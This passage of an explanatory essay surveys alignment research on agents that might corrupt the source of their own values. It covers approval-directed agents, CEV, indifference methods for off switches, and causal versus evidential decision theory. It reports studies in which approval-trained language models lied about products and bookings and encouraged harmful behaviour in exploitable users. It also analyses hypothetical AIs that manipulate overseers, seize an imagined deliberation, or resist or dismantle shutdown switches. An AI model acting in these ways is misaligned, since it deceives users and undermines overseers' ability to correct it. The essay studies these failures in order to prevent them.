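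The design depends on Arthur judging each action by what Hugh, as he is now, would think of it. Hugh would disapprove of the action "start brainwashing Hugh", so Arthur rejects it. An agent that planned to maximize Hugh's approval over time might brainwash him this week to get better ratings next week. The design parallels the solution to the easy problem, with Hugh's present judgement in place of the present utility function.

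In 2018, Demski questioned whether anyone could trust the agent's learned model of human judgement and whether such an agent could compete with one that plans ahead. Both questions were still open in March 2026, when *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* returned to the idea. No real overseer could inspect billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned substitute for Hugh, and nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgements differ from his. The substitute is also limited by what Hugh knows, and if the agent is inventing advanced nanotechnology, he may not understand its plans well enough to have an opinion.

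The 2026 post rejects the algorithms that Christiano proposed for building such agents, but defends the underlying idea by comparing it to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, because as soon as he thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. If some people are motivated this way, a capable mind can have such motives. Engineers still don't know how to produce them, and the post offers no plan for doing so. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good.

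### Labels that can't settle what they mean

Demski's second post describes a related failure that can occur even if the AI manipulates nobody. Suppose designers want an AI to build bridges and train it on labelled examples of bridge-building. To keep it from just producing a video of a bridge, they apply the labels to its model of the physical world instead of its camera images.

But the AI could also conclude that "building a bridge" means "whatever people labelled as building a bridge in the training examples". This interpretation fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does, and better if the labellers made any mistakes. More labels can't rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge.

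Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary cases, including worlds where bridges exist but nobody labels anything, so that the two meanings would give different answers. For this to work, the AI would have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand, which is a large unsolved problem.

Demski's third post proposes "recursive quantilization", in which an agent picks at random from the better options in a trusted range instead of searching for the best one. The agent learns which ranges to trust by the same method, which is repeated at each higher level. Demski said the idea seemed fairly hopeless when he introduced it, and his main worry was that people would struggle to give useful feedback at the higher levels.

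### Chatbots trained on approval

Researchers have since trained language models on user approval and measured the effect on users. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shop assistants. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the customer and judged the service immediately. Satisfaction rose over the course of training while the customer's true utility fell. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the assistant claimed that two did.

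Liang and colleagues trained a second version on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people each tried one of the two versions. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
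|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. The second method works for much the same reason as the envelope does. Once the customer had chosen a product, the assistant's claims about it could not change the simulated outcome.

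The experimenters told the participants what to look for, so the assistant could mislead them about the televisions but had little opportunity to change what they wanted. Hindsight is a good defence against false beliefs, but it would be a much weaker one against an assistant that changed people's tastes, since a customer talked into wanting a worse television might still be pleased with it a month later.

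Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up ratings in conversations resembling therapy. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

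In another setting, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the first model began to talk users out of booking at all. One would expect something like this from Demski's argument against patches. However, the users were simulated and designed to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward a model for such behavior.

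*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. It found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them than the baseline. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better response, so the finding is a reason for caution about training on such ratings but doesn't prove what users prefer.

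*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chatbots in commercial use whose developers decided against training directly on thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give these ratings at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on the ratings would learn to flatter. The developers kept predicted ratings as an additional score for ranking candidate responses, which probably still favours flattery, but less strongly.

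## The agent inside its own utility function

The people in Demski's final example are imaginary, so the AI can't flatter them or mislead them about televisions. It can still have a reason to corrupt their judgement.

This AI has a definite utility function. It aims at coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want after ideal reflection. Demski models CEV as the verdict of an imaginary human society that deliberates under ideal conditions. A complete specification of that society would determine its verdict. This looks like the easy problem, since an observation-utility agent could use the verdict to score its plans and would gain nothing by tampering.

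But no computer could run the whole society, so the AI has to estimate the verdict. It faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but hasn't worked out whether 7,919 is prime faces the same kind of uncertainty.

The members of the ideal society might realise that they are a thought experiment for making decisions about the real world. To decide well, they might then build a detailed simulation of that world, including an exact copy of the AI. Demski supposes, for the sake of argument, that the copy can break out of the simulation and take over the society's deliberation.

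The AI and its copy run the same program on the same inputs, so they make the same choice. Suppose they choose to break out if they can. This achieves nothing in the real world, where there is no simulation to escape from, but the copy in the imaginary society succeeds and makes the society endorse whatever is easiest to satisfy. The AI's choice is therefore correlated with its own utility function, even though the AI never interacts with the society.

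Designers could stipulate that the ideal society never simulates the AI. Demski would rather not rely on this, because he wants the AI's good behaviour to come from its design and not from assumptions about what people will do. A similar correlation would also arise without a break-out if the society predicted the AI accurately and lowered its demands whenever it expected the AI to be idle.

### Holding the verdict fixed

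Suppose the AI runs a city's hospitals. Left alone, the ideal society would settle on demanding values with probability 0.9 and on easy values, which any state of the hospitals satisfies, with probability 0.1. The AI's options have these scores:

| | Demanding values | Easy values |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 10 |
| Idling | 0 | 10 |

Honest work has an expected score of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. The alternative is to seize the deliberation if possible and then idle. If the AI chooses this, its copy does too, and the easy values become certain, so idling scores 10. The AI therefore idles and the patients go untreated.

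Demski's remedy is for the AI to ignore any influence its choice has on its estimate of its utility function, and to act as if it could affect only the real world. The chance of easy values then stays at 0.1 whatever the AI does. Seizing and idling scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and honest work wins with 6.4. In symbols, the AI stops maximizing the first of these sums and maximizes the second:

$$\sum_U P(U \mid a)\,E(U \mid a) \qquad\qquad \sum_U P(U)\,E(U \mid a)$$

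Here $E(U \mid a)$ is the average score that $U$ would give to the real-world results of act $a$. The AI can still revise $P(U)$ when it learns more about the society, but not based on its own choice of act.

This resembles a method called indifference, which Armstrong first developed for AIs with an off switch. An AI that expects someone to switch it off has a reason to disable the switch. Armstrong changes the AI's values rather than making it believe that nobody will ever press the switch, because false beliefs in a very capable AI might have dangerous side effects. The shutdown signal passes through a random event that almost always lets it through. The programmers give each world in which the signal gets through the same value as the otherwise identical world in which the event blocks it. The AI then plans as if the signal would never get through, even though it knows the signal almost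 certainly would.

Armstrong also applies this to an agent whose utility function is about to change from $u$ to $v$. After the change, the agent maximizes

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

where $u \to v$ means that the change goes through and $u \to u$ means that the random event blocks it. If the hospital AI expects 6.4 under its present values and 10 under the easy ones, its expected score after a change is 10 − 10 + 6.4 = 6.4. It has no reason to bring the change about or to prevent it.

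### Causal and evidential decision theory

Demski noticed that his remedy also looks like causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what you should expect on learning that you did it. An AI in the real world can't affect an imaginary society, so CDT gives seizing and idling a score of 1 each. EDT counts the correlation and gives seizing a 10.

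This was a surprising point in CDT's favour, because many researchers around MIRI thought that Newcomb's problem had discredited CDT. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the standard version of the problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a powerful predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. CDT takes both boxes, since the choice can't change their contents, and gets $1,000. EDT takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

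Some theorists fix this by treating an agent as controlling everything that depends on its decision procedure, including predictions and copies of it. An AI built on that principle would regard the copy's break-out as its own doing. Demski therefore needs a reason for the AI to ignore a correlation with its values even though it would benefit from acting on a similar correlation in Newcomb's problem.

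Demski draws on Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, which uses the idea of "direction of fit". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't fix it by writing "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in her record. Konek and Levinstein conclude that an action is good to the extent that it makes the world fit one's desires, whereas a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world.

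Konek and Levinstein test this on a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability $1 - 0.5x$, where $x$ is her confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance of coming out. Her best option is then to be 50 per cent confident about each, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that nobody is in front of her, all ten will come out and her only error will be about the first child, for a total of 1. Konek and Levinstein accept that adopting this belief would make her more accurate. They still think it irrational to hold because, in their view, beliefs shouldn't be judged by what they bring about.

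By this reasoning, the AI's estimate of the verdict is like the detective's record, and the verdict is like the shopping list. An AI that seizes the deliberation is rewriting the list. The analogy explains what is wrong with the seizure, but the AI's beliefs are still accurate, because the verdict really will be easy if it seizes the deliberation. Its mistake must be in how it rates its actions, and Konek and Levinstein recommend CDT for actions.

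### An AI that might be the copy

CDT no longer protects the verdict if the AI can't tell whether it is the copy. An exact copy has the same evidence as the original, so the AI should take seriously the possibility that it is inside the simulation. If it is, breaking out would cause the society to change its verdict.

Cooper and colleagues study this kind of uncertainty in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, because it causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real. The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even a CDT agent takes one box.

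Cooper and colleagues don't discuss CEV, but the same reasoning works against Demski's remedy if the remedy is only CDT. Suppose that both versions of the AI care about the real hospitals, and that each expects the other to work honestly. The AI considers trying to break out and going back to work if nothing happens. If it is the original, it loses 1 in wasted time. If it is the copy, success raises the value of the original's work from 6.4 to 10. At even odds, the expected gain is 0.5 × 3.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, so a CDT agent would try, as it would whenever it thought the chance of being the copy was above about 22 per cent. A larger loss could deter it. If trying meant giving up the day's work, it would lose 5.4 in the real world and would stay honest at even odds.

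Demski's wording is stronger than CDT and covers this case. An AI that acts as if it could affect only the real world will ignore the society even when it might be able to change it. But CDT no longer justifies this indifference. The programmers would also have to define "the real world" so that a copy living in a perfect simulation couldn't misapply the term.

### Robots that don't know their own tastes

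Demski had been looking for a case that would justify CDT since an earlier post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument). In the original smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. CDT smokes, while EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Demski thought the problem was badly posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but people who followed EDT wouldn't smoke, so the correlation would disappear.

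His version uses robots. In each robot, the part that makes decisions uses the robot's utility function, but the part that forms beliefs can't access it. Half of the robots love smoking and value it at +10. The others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of those robots, whether or not they smoke.

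A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has an even chance of being on the list. Smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40, and abstaining is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50, so it smokes. This is the right choice, since the hunter will destroy it whether or not it smokes.

EDT is more complicated because the evidence depends on what other robots do. If only smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would mean certain destruction, so they would all stop. But if robots smoked only in occasional random experiments, smoking would carry no information, and smoke-lovers would all start. A reader calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, behaviour settles where smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as robots that smoke only by accident. If accidents happen 1 per cent of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 per cent of the time and otherwise give up 10 utility without gaining anything.

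The robots resemble the CEV agent in that their choices are evidence about a utility function they don't know. But they have no incentive to wirehead. A smoke-lover evaluates every outcome by its actual tastes, and it abstains because smoking would suggest that it is on the hunter's list. The case supports CDT's rule of not treating such evidence as influence, but it is less informative about an agent that could benefit from having different values.

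### Treutlein's reversed case

Johannes Treutlein, who also works on decision theory, replied in the comments with a case that goes against CDT. His robots don't mind being destroyed, but smoking makes a smoke-lover happy and then terribly ill, at a cost of 100, unless the hunter gets to it first. The smoke-lover's payoffs in the two cases are:

| Case | Choice | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
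| Demski's | Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Demski's | Abstain | −100 | 0 |
| Treutlein's | Smoke | 10 | −90 |
| Treutlein's | Abstain | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover using CDT now values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0, so it abstains. A smoke-lover using EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, which means a robot that smokes is certain to be destroyed before it falls ill, so it smokes and gains 10.

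Another reader defended CDT by retelling the story with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones for life. Someone with no insight into their own character, in a kingdom of mostly evil people, should surely leave the sword alone. This argument would be persuasive if the robot had only its beliefs to go on, but its decision module is already calculating with a smoke-lover's tastes, and EDT uses that fact.

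Treutlein blamed an inconsistency in the calculation. A smoke-lover works out the chance that it dislikes smoking, then scores that possibility using a smoke-lover's tastes. Ordinarily, he pointed out, one would weight each type's tastes by the probability of being that type. That seems sensible for robots, but for the CEV agent it produces the first of the two sums above, by which the agent should seize the deliberation.

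### Demski's revised rule

Treutlein's case, among other considerations, had almost persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. In October 2017 he proposed a compromise. The agent should choose the act that is the best intervention, given the evidence that it chose that act:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} E(U \mid do(a),\, a^*)$$

The term $do(a)$ means making $a$ happen, rather than learning that it happened. Demski illustrates the rule with a football fan who can't remember which team he supports but nearly always reaches for the right team's mug. Once he knows which mug he is going to buy, he has good evidence that it is the right one, and switching to another would be a mistake.

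In Demski's own case, smoking adds 10 whatever the smoke-lover learns about its choice, so only smoking passes the test. In Treutlein's case, smoking passes because a robot that learns it will smoke can be sure it will be destroyed. Abstaining can pass too, since a robot that learns it will abstain remains unsure of its type and finds smoking too risky. When both pass, the rule doesn't determine which one the robot should choose.

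The rule has a worse defect when applied to the CEV agent, which Demski didn't try. If the hospital AI learns that it will work honestly, the verdict is probably demanding, and work scores 6.4 while idling scores 1. If it learns that it will seize the deliberation and idle, the verdict is certainly easy. Idling and honest work then both score 10, so the AI has no reason to change its mind. Both choices pass the rule, and an AI that picked the one with the higher score would seize the deliberation. Demski worried that choosing by expected score would bring back EDT's mistakes.

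More self-knowledge might remove the problem. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, another post from 2017, Demski argued that CDT and EDT agree if an agent knows enough about how it decides, because it then learns nothing new from its act. Such an agent's choice would give it no new evidence about the verdict. The agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and betray its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) said that the hardest remaining assumption to accept was that only the agent's decision affects what it ends up doing when it randomises.

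Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, offer another way to handle agents that don't know their own utilities. Their "self-confident" agent calculates as if it were certain of the beliefs, utilities and options it actually has, even when it isn't. They don't discuss Demski's robots, but their method works well for these cases. A self-confident smoke-lover calculates as if its destruction were certain, so it smokes in Demski's case (−90 against −100) and in Treutlein's (10 against 0), under either CDT or EDT. The method also leads to some very odd behaviour, since the agent would bet its life against a nickel that its utilities are what they are, without being able to explain why. And it can't help the CEV agent, because no part of that agent contains the society's verdict in the way that a robot's decision module already contains its tastes.

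### The link to corrigibility

Demski's August post suggested that CDT, indifference, stable pointers and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) might all come from the same idea. An agent that doesn't treat the source of its values as something to influence would leave that source alone, and so wouldn't resist correction. He called this picture "a little too clean", and the later cases support his doubt. CDT stops protecting the verdict when the agent might be the copy, and the rule Demski devised to improve on CDT can approve the seizure.

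In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) objects to the method used throughout this exchange, citing Demski's smoking robots and Treutlein's work as examples. People start from a verdict about a case ("the robot should smoke") and count it in favour of whichever theory delivers it. DiGiovanni argues that to give a verdict is only to assert that there are good reasons for an act, so the reasons have to be convincing by themselves. This is a fair objection to treating the CEV example as evidence that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice. It matters less to a designer, who has a good reason for wanting the AI to leave the deliberation alone. The AI is supposed to serve the society's values, and the seizure would replace them.

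Corrigibility is the weakest part of the link. A programmer reaching for the off switch is in the real world, and an AI that stops her causes the hospitals to keep running as it thinks best. Under CDT, that is a reason to stop her, even with the ideal society's verdict held fixed. Indifference removes the motive, but Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI also has no reason to look after the switch and might dismantle it for raw materials. It might also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it. He therefore thinks designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.
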